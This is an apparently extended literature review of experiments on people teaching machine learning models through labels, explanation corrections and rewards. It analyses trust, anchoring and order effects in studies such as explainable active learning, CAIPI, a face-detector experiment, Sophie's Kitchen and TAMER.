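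In the first version of their paper, Ghai and colleagues compared the groups' average agreement and found a significant overall difference (p = 0.049). Follow-up comparisons showed that the plain and explanation groups differed, but that difference includes the effect of the prediction itself. The comparison between the coactive and explanation groups, which isolates the effect of the reasons, was not significant. The final version uses regressions that also account for differences between people, and for agreement it reports only how the effect of explanations varied with knowledge of the task. The increases from 58.3% to 62.9% and, later, from 55.8% to 60.0% are therefore descriptive.

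### Anchoring and task knowledge

The researchers used each person's score on the 20 practice cases as a measure of task knowledge. Compared with showing the prediction alone, showing the reasons raised label accuracy for the more knowledgeable people and lowered it for the less knowledgeable. This widened the gap between the two groups, which the researchers had expected explanations to narrow.

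This is an interaction, with a coefficient of 0.67 and a standard error of 0.29 (p = 0.03). If practice scores and label accuracy are both measured as fractions between 0 and 1, adding the reasons widens the difference in label accuracy between two people whose practice scores differ by 10 percentage points by 6.7 points, or slightly more than one label in 20. The averages of the two groups can be close even if the reasons affected individuals quite strongly, because some people's gains offset other people's losses.

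Agreement had a similar pattern. When shown the reasons, less knowledgeable people tended to agree with the model more, and more knowledgeable people less, but the result was weak (p = 0.10), or "marginally significant" according to Ghai and colleagues. The reasons also increased the share of agreements that were wrong among less knowledgeable people and reduced it among more knowledgeable people (coefficient −0.89, standard error 0.45, p = 0.05). The researchers found no such pattern for rejecting correct predictions.

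The experiment suggests that explanations make errors more persuasive to people who know little about the task and easier to catch for people who know more. It doesn't show that explanations make people in general accept more errors. In terms of the anchoring model, only the more knowledgeable people copied selectively.

The three results are less independent than they may appear. They all come from the same labels, and accepting more wrong predictions necessarily lowers label accuracy, other things being equal. The result for wrong agreement also has borderline statistical significance. Its coefficient of −0.89 is 1.98 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.048 under a normal distribution and 0.057 under a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom.

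Twenty practice cases are also a rough test of knowledge, since luck often moves such a score by 10 points. This noise usually makes an interaction harder to detect rather than creating one, but in groups of 12 a few unusual people can produce a steep slope. The score may also reflect effort. Online workers who concentrated during practice probably read the bars more carefully later, and if so, the explanations helped people who paid attention rather than people who knew more.

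### Trust in the weak and the strong model

After teaching each model, participants rated how far they would trust it in use, how satisfied they were with the work, and how demanding it was. Ghai (2023), in the thesis *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model and group | Trust | Satisfaction | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
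| Early, plain | 3.14 | 4.23 | 2.08 |
| Early, coactive | 3.83 | 3.69 | 2.71 |
| Early, explanation | 2.42 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Late, plain | 3.00 | 4.18 | 2.25 |
| Late, coactive | 2.71 | 3.63 | 2.67 |
| Late, explanation | 2.99 | 3.35 | 3.14 |

The explanation group trusted the late model 0.57 points more than the early one, while the plain group trusted it 0.14 points less. This difference matches the interaction in the regression (0.70, p = 0.03) and is the basis for the claim that explanations help calibrate trust. However, the two groups trusted the late model equally. The explanations made people more suspicious of the weak early model, but no more confident in the strong late one than people who saw no explanation.

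Teso and Kersting had predicted this kind of problem in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). They argued that neither plain active learning nor coactive learning gives people reason to trust the learner, because it keeps picking cases it is uncertain about and likely to get wrong. Consistent with that argument, the plain group's ratings stayed nearly flat even though the late model's accuracy was more than 13 points higher than the early model's.

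The coactive group's rating of 3.83 for the early model is probably a misprint, since the first version of the paper gives 2.80. The researchers also write that the explanation group trusted the early model less than both other groups did, and that predictions alone did not calibrate trust. If 3.83 were right, the coactive group's trust would have fallen by more than a point when the model got better, and that would have been the most striking result in the table.

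The trust result is more reliable than most of the others because it appeared in both analyses. In the first, the interaction was significant between the explanation and plain groups (p = 0.02) and weaker between the explanation and coactive groups (p = 0.08). But the instructions had told participants that the two systems would differ in starting performance and ability to learn, so they had a reason to look for a difference. They also probably judged the models by how plausible the bars looked. A model's reasons are odd after training on two cases and more sensible after 200, so plausibility and accuracy rose together here. A harder test would have included an accurate model with strange reasons or an inaccurate model with sensible ones.

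Ghai and colleagues also found what they call "blind" trust among people without AI experience, who trusted the models exceptionally highly when they saw no predictions or explanations. Those who saw explanations gave more moderate ratings (interaction p = 0.05). However, only 11 participants had no AI experience, fewer than four per group on average, and their ratings in the plain group varied widely, so one or two unusually trusting people could have produced this result.

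### Workload and satisfaction

Explanations were associated with a higher workload than plain active learning, but only among people with some AI experience (p = 0.04). The researchers suggest that these people examined the explanations more carefully. Average workload was also higher in the coactive group, which saw no explanations, than in the plain group. For the early model, this difference was about two-thirds as large as the difference between the explanation and plain groups. Writing comments may have caused some of the increase, since people in the coactive and explanation groups commented on 80% of cases on average, while the plain group had no comment box.

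The first version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that the coactive and explanation groups found the work less demanding than the plain group did, and took this as evidence that checking a prediction is easier than making one. The averages for the early model were 4.08, 3.29 and 2.91 in that version, and 2.08, 2.71 and 3.00 in the final one. Reversing a five-point scale turns 3.29 into exactly 2.71, and the other pairs nearly match in the same way. It looks as if the researchers first read the scale backwards and later corrected it. The final version is presumably correct, but the reversal is a good reason to replicate the result.

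Explanations lowered satisfaction only among people with a low need for cognition, meaning a weaker tendency to seek out demanding thinking (interaction p = 0.05). The researchers measured this trait with two questions from a standard scale. People who scored low also found the work more demanding than others did, except in the coactive group, where they only had to accept or reject a prediction (p = 0.01). Ghai and colleagues conclude that showing the prediction without reasons may suit these people best. That would spare them effort but also remove any help the reasons give in judging the model.

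Their first analysis found lower satisfaction in the explanation group as a whole. It also included a question, omitted from the final version, about whether the system's performance was due to the quality of the participant's own input (1) or to the system's ability to learn (5). For the early model, the plain group averaged 4.42 and the explanation group 3.36, so people who saw the explanations gave themselves more credit. The researchers suspected that seeing the model's bad reasoning was frustrating and made its limits obvious.

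### What teachers said about the reasons

The explanation group judged 480 cases and left 258 comments on the explanations. About 45% of the comments were unusable, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement. The researchers sorted the remaining 142 into six types:

| What the comment was about | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raising or lowering a weight | 81 | Being married counts for too much |
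| Removing or adding an attribute, or reversing its effect | 28 | Surprise that being female lowers the prediction |
| Ranking or comparing attributes | 12 | Occupation should outrank marital status |
| Combinations of attributes | 10 | Hours matter less in farming and fishing |
| How the bars lead to the prediction | 6 | Every bar points up, yet the prediction is low |
| Changes in the explanations over time | 5 | The weights for one job keep jumping around |

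In the coactive group, most comments were about the person's job, which was often not what the model weighted most. The explanation group commented on a wider range of attributes, so the bars seem to have drawn people's attention to parts of the model they would not otherwise have thought about. The bars also limited people's attention, since only one participant asked for an attribute that was not on screen. Most people commented only on the attribute that looked most wrong, and they rarely gave more than a direction ("more" or "less"). Some complained about the same weight in case after case, as if they had a value in mind and were steering the model towards it.

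A system would have trouble using such comments directly. Ghai and colleagues warn that people who fix one attribute at a time can produce a model that fits the cases they looked at but fails elsewhere. The comments on race and gender are also ambiguous. Someone who objects that being female lowers the prediction may mean that the model is inaccurate, or that it should not use gender at all. Incomes in the census data may well have differed by gender, so removing the attribute could make the model fairer but slightly less accurate by the experiment's measure.

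The ratings of the model's rationale were more promising. On average, participants rated the reasons behind correct predictions higher than those behind incorrect ones, for both the early and the late model (p < 0.01). This suggests that people can tell good reasons from bad ones at least some of the time. But participants may have given low ratings whenever they disagreed with the prediction. Since their labels were right more often than not, wrong predictions would then tend to get lower ratings even if nobody had learned anything from the bars.

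To check whether the ratings added anything to the labels, the researchers looked at agreements and disagreements separately. When participants rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its reasons higher if it was correct, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10), though it may have been larger for the late model (p = 0.07). The researchers call this "weak rejection" and suggest that a learner could treat such labels as less certain. When participants accepted a prediction, their ratings did not distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Anchoring leads people to accept wrong predictions, and a learner that used the ratings to find doubtful labels would have missed those errors.

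### How much weight the results can bear

The number of comparisons adds to the statistical problem of small groups. For each outcome, the researchers began with the interactions between the group and four other factors (stage, task knowledge, AI experience and need for cognition), then removed the non-significant ones. Each interaction involves two comparisons, because the regression compares two groups with a reference group. That makes eight comparisons for each of the 11 outcomes the paper reports: four measures of the model, four of the labels and three of the teacher's experience.

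Out of 88 comparisons, about four would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if explanations had no effect. Ghai and colleagues report seven at 0.05 or lower. The estimate of four is only a rough guide because many of the outcomes are related. A simple correction for the eight comparisons within a single outcome would set the threshold at about 0.006, and none of the seven results meets it. The lowest p-value, 0.01, concerns workload in the coactive group, not explanations.

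The result on trust calibration deserves more confidence than the one on anchoring. The researchers predicted before the experiment that explanations would help to calibrate trust, and both of their analyses supported this. The anchoring result went against their prediction and took a different form in each analysis. It is plausible, because people are often persuaded by arguments they cannot check, but it should count as a hypothesis for a larger study, not an established effect.

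It is also unclear how the results would carry over to experts. The participants were crowdworkers who bore no consequences if the model failed, as Ghai and colleagues acknowledge. "High task knowledge" meant a good score at guessing census incomes after a short practice session. Doctors or lawyers who label cases in their own field know far more about it than the best participants here knew about incomes, so the interaction may be good news for them, but their models would also be more complicated. Five bars from eight attributes are about as easy to check as an explanation can be, and some participants were still confused by the starting point of the sum. With hundreds of attributes, or with approximate explanations of a neural network, even an expert might struggle to notice a faulty reason.

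### What later studies add

No direct replication seems to have been published, though someone may have run a similar experiment under another name. Ghai's thesis reprints the study without new participants. *XAL* (2023) shares the name but uses explanations to help a text classifier learn and choose which texts to have labeled. In one of its tests, people gave explanations to the model rather than receiving them from it. Three doctoral students wrote the explanations in place of ChatGPT, and the classifiers performed somewhat worse.

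Related experiments also suggest that explanations increase anchoring, but none of them involved teaching a live model. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, a 2025 experiment on predicting sale prices, people made their own prediction and then revised it with help from an AI. Those who saw feature-importance explanations from SHAP, a standard method, tended to finish closer to the AI's prediction. The two groups without explanations had 69 and 74 people, so the study was much larger than Ghai and colleagues' study. However, the AI gave people advice and did not learn from them by asking about the cases it was least sure of.

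*Closing the Loop* (2023) gave annotators explanations from ChatGPT while they decided whether social media posts were sponsored. The annotators agreed with each other more often and identified openly disclosed advertisements slightly better, but they labelled 9.46% more posts as sponsored. They may have agreed more because they all understood the posts better, or because they all followed the same cue.

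Ghai's thesis describes an older and seemingly less worrying result. Rosenthal and Dey gave people contextual information and the system's prediction, and found that both improved label accuracy. But they used an offline questionnaire with no active learning algorithm, so the predictions were not necessarily for the cases hardest for a learner. In the live experiment, the coactive group was 4.6 points less accurate than the plain group with the early model and 4.6 points more accurate with the late one.

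## Experiments in which people correct a classifier's explanations

In the explainable active learning experiment, people could complain about a model's reasons, but the model learned only from their labels. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) also lets the teacher correct the reasons. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced this kind of training and CAIPI, an algorithm that turns each correction into new training examples.

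### How a correction becomes training data

CAIPI starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and then repeats four steps:

1. The model selects a case, usually one it is uncertain about, and predicts its label.
2. A separate program computes an explanation, and the teacher sees the case, the prediction and the explanation together.
3. The teacher corrects the prediction or the explanation if either is wrong.
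4. The algorithm adds the teacher's answer to the training data and retrains the model.

If the prediction is wrong, the teacher only supplies the right label. CAIPI treats the reasons as wrong too, so the teacher doesn't correct them separately. XIL adds the case where the prediction is right but the reasons are wrong. For example, a spam filter might correctly mark a message as spam, but mainly because it contains the word "Monday", which happened to appear in most of the spam in its training data. A teacher who could give only a label would answer "spam" and leave the fault in place. Under XIL, the teacher can also cross out "Monday".

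CAIPI then turns the correction into counterexamples. It copies the message several times, replaces "Monday" with something else in each copy, and labels every copy "spam". These copies train the filter to classify the message as spam with or without "Monday". At three copies per crossed-out word, a teacher who crosses out two words adds six examples.

Teso and Kersting explain why this works for a linear classifier, which scores each case by a weighted sum of its features. The type they consider keeps every training example at least a fixed distance from the boundary between the two categories, and only the examples at exactly that distance determine where the boundary lies. Suppose two copies at that distance differ only in feature $j$, which has the value $v_1$ in one and $v_2$ in the other. Their scores are equal, so

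$$w_j\,(v_1 - v_2) = 0$$

and the weight $w_j$ must be zero. Copies further from the boundary don't impose this condition, so in practice the counterexamples push the weight towards zero without guaranteeing that it gets there.

The explanations came from LIME, a standard method that makes many altered versions of a case, for example by deleting words, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a short weighted sum to those predictions, giving most importance to the versions closest to the original. The words with non-zero weights are the explanation. LIME works with any classifier, but its explanations are approximations. They can also differ between runs for the same prediction, because LIME picks the alterations at random. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times per case and kept the features that came up most often, but a teacher may still correct an error in LIME's explanation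 instead of an error in the model.

### Better models from simulated corrections

To test whether corrections improve a model, Teso and Kersting used 70,000 pictures of clothes, each with a small square of pixels in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the type of garment in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections classified 97.8% of the training pictures correctly but only 48.2% of the test pictures, because it had learned to rely on the square. One counterexample per training picture raised test accuracy to 82.1%, and five raised it to 85.8%. An existing method that directly penalizes the network for being sensitive to the square reached 85.3%.

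A program supplied the corrections, which were always right and complete. Few people would mark the square in tens of thousands of pictures, and some would miss it or also mark part of the garment. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to counterexamples from unreliable teachers but did not test this.

The effect of good corrections also depends on whether the model can use them. In another test, two rules fitted all the labels equally well, so labels alone could not show which one the teacher had in mind. One rule was that the four corners of a small image had the same colour, and the other was that three pixels in the top row had different colours. Corrections steered one classifier clearly towards the intended rule, but had little effect on another that was poorly suited to rules involving only a few features.

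People had corrected explanations before CAIPI. In 2015, Kulesza, Burnett, Wong and Stumpf proposed explanatory debugging, in which the system explains itself to the user and the user corrects it in return. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani et al., 2026) cites their work as evidence that laypeople can quickly adapt a filter to their own needs. Teso and Kersting point out that such work focused on simple models, such as naive Bayes, whereas CAIPI can be used with any classifier.

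### Trust among students who watched the lessons

Teso and Kersting also gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning. The questionnaire described a system that was learning to classify three-by-three black-and-white images, which counted as positive if both top corners were white. Students saw three lessons of five rounds each. In every lesson, the system got the first three images wrong and the last two right, and a knowledgeable annotator supplied the correct labels.

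The lessons differed only in the explanations. The first had none. The second highlighted the two pixels that mattered most to the system, and from the fourth round these were the two top corners. The third also highlighted two pixels, but they never settled on the corners. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of students:

| Students who answered yes (of 17) | No explanations | Reasons became correct | Reasons stayed wrong |
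|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The predictions were identical, so the students were responding to the reasons. Teso and Kersting conclude that explanations adjust trust appropriately, and the third lesson supports this, because a system with the wrong rule would probably fail on new images. The evidence that good reasons raise trust is weaker, since only two more students believed the system classified correctly when they saw good reasons than when they saw none. Ghai and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their trust ratings.

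However, the students only watched someone else supply the labels, and nobody corrected an explanation. They also had the rule on the page in front of them, so they could check each highlighted pixel against it. A teacher who can recognize a tumour but couldn't write down a rule for doing so would find bad reasons harder to spot.

The longer version, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, warns that a model that has seen very few examples can give arbitrarily bad explanations. These give the teacher plenty to correct but may also draw attention to irrelevant details. Teso and Kersting suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds. This would spare teachers the weakest explanations, but it would also hide the flaws that made Ghai and colleagues' participants distrust the early model.

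### Giving feedback can lower trust

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) describe a controlled experiment with a simulated object detector. People who gave feedback trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response.

Correcting a detector requires people to find its errors, and they may remember those errors better than its successes. They may also take a request for help as a sign that the detector needs it. The loss of trust was poorly calibrated, because it also occurred when the detector was improving. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on objective and subjective tasks, and describes the same loss on tasks with an objectively correct answer.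 This result may not carry over to preference labels, which often have no correct answer.

Lower trust isn't necessarily bad for teaching. A suspicious teacher may check predictions more carefully and accept fewer wrong ones. But a teacher who thinks their feedback has achieved nothing may stop giving it or refuse to use the finished system.

### The choice of cases matters more than the display of confidence

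Trust also depends on which cases the teacher sees. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a simulated classifier that sorted pictures of dogs by breed. The experiment used five rules for selecting the training images and seven displays of the classifier's confidence, including no display, percentages, bar charts and maps of the whole set of images. The analysis covers 605 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom used one combination of rule and display.

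Participants checked the classifier's labels on 25 training images and waited about ten seconds while it supposedly updated. They then judged 25 test images, this time without any display of confidence. The classifier did not learn anything, and the researchers drew everyone's test images in the same way, so differences between the groups must have come from the training session. Participants rated trust on seven-point scales:

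| Images shown in training | Labels changed in the test | Trust, rated image by image | Trust, rated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high confidence | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 |
| From high to low confidence | 17% | 5.51 | 4.55 |
| Random | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 |
| From low to high confidence | 18% | 5.62 | 4.46 |
| All low confidence | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 |

People who had seen only low-confidence images, as they would under uncertainty sampling, changed twice as many labels as those who had seen only high-confidence images. They also rated the classifier as more deceptive, and their final trust ratings were 0.89 points lower. That difference is about 0.7 standard deviations if the spreads in the paper are standard errors, as their size suggests.

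Iuzzolino and colleagues treat low trust as a drawback of uncertainty sampling and suggest that random or ordered selection could be a compromise. However, their simulated classifier was probably wrong on about a fifth of the test images, because it gave the correct label with a probability equal to its confidence, which averaged 71% to 82% depending on the pair of breeds. People who changed 22% of the labels were therefore changing about the right number, and people who changed 11% must have left many errors in place. Iuzzolino and colleagues don't report whether people changed the right labels, so we can't tell which group's trust was better calibrated.

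The displays of confidence made a difference only in combination with particular selection rules, and the researchers conclude that the choice of images matters more. But the displays didn't give reasons for the classifier's confidence and disappeared before the test, so reasons that stay on screen could have a larger effect.

The experiment is also a weak test of Iuzzolino and colleagues' suggestion that an early run of confident answers can anchor people's trust. If so, people who saw the high-confidence images first should have trusted the classifier more than people who saw them last. The high-confidence-first group gave slightly higher final ratings (4.55 against 4.46) but slightly lower ratings during the test (5.51 against 5.62), and the two groups changed about the same number of labels.

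### First impressions of a video search tool

An order effect is a change in judgement caused only by the order in which people see good and bad outputs. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, found one among students who used a video search tool to check whether a kitchen's staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could search 30 cooking videos for a combination of action, object and place, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches.

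Four of the rules involved things the tool recognized well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. Half of the students started with the rules that showed the tool's strengths, and half with the rules that showed its weaknesses. Within each half, some students also saw explanations, which consisted of the video segments behind each answer, the activities the tool had detected in them, and its confidence in each part. The analysis covers 110 students, with 26 to 29 in each of the four groups.

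Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more errors in judging the rules than students who saw its weaknesses first. From the published statistics, the difference was about half a standard deviation. Nourani and colleagues believe that the students who saw the strengths first had come to rely on the tool and failed to check it when they reached the rules it handled badly. Those who saw the weaknesses first later underestimated how well the tool recognized things like carrots, also by about half a standard deviation.

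Explanations reduced the number of searches that students ran for each rule, but they did not remove the order effect and had no significant effect on errors. At the end, students predicted whether the tool would match particular images to particular searches. Those who had seen explanations got 59.9% right and those who had not got 60.1%, when guessing would give about 50%. Students who had seen explanations were nevertheless more confident in their predictions. A teacher who is wrongly confident about what a learner will do next is likely to aim feedback at the wrong gaps in its knowledge.

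These students weren't teaching, however. They could not correct the tool, and they chose which videos to watch. The tool also made false matches much easier to find than missed matches, because false matches appeared in a short list and missed matches were in the usually longer list of non-matches. Relying on the tool saved a lot of work, which probably made first impressions more important.

### A face detector that improved or got worse

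Pesenti and colleagues tested for order effects in a task much closer to XIL, with 713 people recruited through the website Prolific. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box where a face detector had supposedly found it. The box served as the explanation because it marked what had led the detector to report a face. Participants had six seconds to either click a button to confirm the box or click on a better position. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves.

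They measured feedback accuracy as the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered, and agreement as the overlap between that box and the detector's:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|\text{face} \cap \text{participant's box}|}{|\text{face}|} \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{detector's box} \cap \text{participant's box}|}{|\text{detector's box}|}$$

Confirming a box gives an agreement of 1. In the first experiment, half of the misplaced boxes overlapped the face by 25% and half missed it completely, so someone who corrected them all perfectly would have an average agreement of 0.125. This is the baseline for judging whether people gave in to the detector's errors. Participants reported their trust by rating four statements from 1 to 7, including one about whether the detector was reliable.

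The first experiment tested for order effects within a session. Each of the 359 participants judged 40 images, and the detector was right on 60% of them. For one group its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it stayed at 60%, and for a third it fell from 80% to 40%.

The second experiment, with 354 participants, looked for effects between sessions. In the first session the detector was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the detector was supposedly updated with feedback from all users, and everyone judged the same 40 images in a second session, in which it was right 60% of the time. The results below for this experiment come from the second session. Pesenti and colleagues don't report standardized effect sizes, so the last column estimates them from the published means and standard deviations,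 which are rounded:

| Measure | Accuracy rose | Accuracy level | Accuracy fell | Rose vs fell (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Within a session** | | | | |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Agreement with misplaced boxes, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Trust (1–7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 0.1 |
| **Between sessions** | | | | |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
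| Feedback accuracy on misplaced boxes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Agreement | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.2 |
| Trust (1–7) | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 | 0.0 |

The order of errors most clearly affected agreement within a session. On difficult images, people who saw most of the errors early agreed less with misplaced boxes than people in the other two groups (p = 0.027 and p < 0.001). Their agreement was closer to the baseline of 0.125, so seeing errors early made them better at resisting later ones. Their trust ratings did not differ, which suggests that they were unaware of the change and means that a questionnaire alone would have missed it.

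Between sessions, the order had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. People whose detector had improved corrected misplaced boxes slightly less accurately afterwards. Within a session, people whose detector got worse did slightly better on misplaced boxes than people whose detector stayed level (0.70 against 0.67). The researchers offer possible reasons for both accuracy results but warn that the results may be noise.

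That warning is reasonable, even though some of the p-values are as low as 0.001. The analysis accounted for differences in people's overall accuracy, but not in how strongly misplaced boxes affected them, which can make small differences between groups look more certain than they are. Each group also saw the images in one fixed order, so a few images that happened to be next to each other in one of these orders could have caused part of an effect.

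The experiments had about 119 people per group, so they cannot rule out an effect of order on reported trust smaller than about 0.36 standard deviations, but they make a large effect unlikely.

On difficult images, people often moved correct boxes off the face, and this had little to do with order. When the box was exactly right, agreement in the first experiment was 0.92 on easy images but only 0.67 on difficult ones. These unnecessary corrections reduced accuracy on difficult images far more than any order effect did. In a real XIL system, some of these corrections could become counterexamples that teach the model to ignore the right part of the image.

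### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Nourani and colleagues warn designers about first impressions, whereas Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for XIL. Their results differ less than their conclusions. Both studies found that early errors made people rely less on the system, and in each the largest difference was about half a standard deviation. But in the face detector study, that difference appeared only on difficult images with misplaced boxes, which made up 8 of the 40 images, and it almost disappeared when averaged over the whole session.

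The tasks also gave people different reasons to rely on the system. People could check a box by glancing at one picture, and confirming it took as many clicks as correcting it. Checking the video tool's answer could require watching several videos. Pesenti and colleagues emphasize that their participants judged the images they were given and could correct the explanations, as in typical uses of XIL, whereas Nourani's students chose what to inspect and did not correct anything.

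However, XIL systems usually use uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. If these cases are also difficult for people, and the model's explanations for them are often wrong, the kind of image that produced the order effect could make up much more than a fifth of a session. Pesenti and colleagues recommend showing items in random order within a session. This would prevent long runs of good or bad explanations, but it would not change which cases the teacher sees.

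### What a six-second perceptual task leaves untested

The face detector study measured the effect of order, not of explanations. Everyone saw a box and could correct it. Without a group that located the faces without seeing boxes and a group that gave no feedback, the study can't show how much the boxes anchored people, or whether correcting them lowered trust as it did for Honeycutt and colleagues. Average trust was only just above 3 on the seven-point scale, but that may be appropriate for a detector that misplaces 40% of its boxes.

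The task also required almost no knowledge, since anyone can recognize a face and the correct explanation was visible, though blurred, in every picture. XIL is most useful when the correct reason is harder to see. Pesenti and colleagues give the example of an X-ray classifier that relies on something in the background of the scan, which a teacher has to recognize as medically irrelevant. A test with faces cannot show whether the effect of explanations depends on task knowledge, as it seemed to in Ghai and colleagues' experiment.

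Six seconds is enough time to react to a box, but not to read an argument, compare several reasons or consult a reference. A persuasive paragraph might anchor people more strongly than a misplaced box, or a careful reader might notice its flaws. The instructions also told people to move a box if they thought it could be even slightly better placed, which may have made them more willing to disagree than an annotator who has to write out each correction.

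The sessions were also short. At six seconds per image, 40 images take at most four minutes, so participants had about two minutes to form first impressions before the detector's accuracy changed. People who work with the same model for weeks could develop much firmer expectations, or get tired and start confirming everything.

The detector was fictitious and did not change in response to corrections, so the experiments could not show whether small errors in feedback build up or average out over many rounds.

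## Experiments in which a reinforcement learning agent informs its trainer

A live agent changes as people teach it, unlike the fictitious face detector. Some of the earliest evidence on how people teach such an agent comes from Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which players use rewards to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake.

### How people used rewards in Sophie's Kitchen

The robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It learns by standard Q-learning. Players drag the mouse up to send a positive reward or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They can also click on an object to show that the reward is about it, but in the first study the algorithm did not use these clicks.

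In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to play a game in which they taught a robot a task. All but one succeeded, but they didn't use rewards the way Q-learning assumes. Fifteen people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what the robot should pick up next, although the instructions had described rewards as feedback. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object the robot had last used.

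Q-learning applies a reward to the action the robot just took, even when the player means it as a hint about what to do next. Suppose the robot turns to face the shelf and the player rewards the bowl, meaning "pick this up". With the game's learning rate of 0.3 and every estimate at zero, a reward of 1 raises the estimate for turning to 0.3 and leaves the estimate for picking up the bowl at zero.

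Almost 70% of the rewards were positive, and most players favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Perhaps they wanted to encourage it. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that players gave up on negative rewards because the robot seemed to ignore them, since a Q-learning agent often shows no immediate reaction.

Players learned a fair amount about the robot just by watching. Many noticed that clicking on objects had no special effect and stopped doing it. They also gave more rewards per action as training went on, whereas trainers in several other studies gave fewer. In interviews, they said they had realized at some point that their feedback was helping. They were right, but Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. An agent that showed its progress sooner might have received more of its feedback when it was most useful.

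### Guidance and gaze

*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006) describes several modified versions of the game. In one, players could guide the robot as well as reward it, by clicking on an object to make it choose an action involving that object. Non-expert players who could give guidance needed about half as many attempts to teach the task as players who could give only rewards (14.6 against 28.5), and their robots failed less often while learning.

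In another version, the robot also used gaze. Before acting, it found the actions whose Q-values were close to the highest and looked for one second at the object each involved. If picking up the spoon and picking up the bowl seemed about equally good, it looked at one and then the other. Players could therefore see which options it was choosing between and click on an object to guide its choice.

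The researchers put this version online and compared it with the version that had guidance but no gaze, apparently using data from 53 people. With gaze, 48% of players' guidance came when the robot had three or more options, compared with 36% without gaze (p = 0.027). Guidance given when the robot had three or fewer options made up 79% of the total with gaze and 85% without it (p = 0.015). Both measures include moments with exactly three options. Players gave 21% of their guidance when the robot had four or five options with gaze, and 15% without it. For one or two options, the shares were 52% and 64%.

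So players seem to have moved some of their guidance to the moments when the robot needed it. Both p-values are one-tailed, though, and in a two-tailed test the first would be about 0.055. A simpler explanation may be that players gave more guidance at uncertain moments because they had more time to give it. Each look took a second, so the robot with gaze waited longer when it had more options, while the other robot always waited for the same time.

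Better timing did not clearly improve learning. In their review, Li and colleagues write that the agent's gaze reduced redundant guidance but did not further improve its learning. The MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, recommends gaze as a way to elicit the best possible training, but the clear gain in learning came from letting players give guidance.

Thomaz and colleagues also had 18 people teach a physical robot, Leonardo, the names of three buttons by pointing and speaking. For half of them, the robot followed their gestures with its eyes and shrugged when it was confused. These people asked it to point to a named button 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times in the other group (p = 0.015), because they could already see whether it had looked at the right one. However, the participants did not teach Leonardo with rewards, and its gaze showed what it had noticed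 rather than why it would act.

### How a TAMER agent learns from its trainer

A TAMER agent considers only the feedback it expects from its trainer for the next action, whereas the robot in Sophie's Kitchen also counts later rewards. Li and colleagues used a TAMER agent that plays Tetris. For every place where the next piece could land, the agent works out how 46 features of the board would change, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. It predicts a reward from those changes and picks the placement with the highest prediction. The trainer has one button worth +1 and another worth −1, and can press either several times for emphasis. Because people respond late, the agent divides the credit for a press among recent moves according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one.

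The agent then adjusts its predictions to reduce the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it received. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5 for a placement that leaves a hole, and the trainer presses the negative button twice. The agent lowers its prediction for that placement and for others that change the board in similar ways. It learns nothing from a move if the trainer doesn't press a button. A careless press can do more harm than no press because it changes how the agent judges many future placements.

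### Two displays for Tetris trainers

The experiment tested whether trainers would teach better if the agent showed them something about its learning. Li, Hung and colleagues first reported it in 2013 in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, and the longer article analyses the same people. The researchers recruited 70 people online and removed 19 who never started training or returned with the wrong ID. The remaining 51 could train their agents as often as they liked for seven days.

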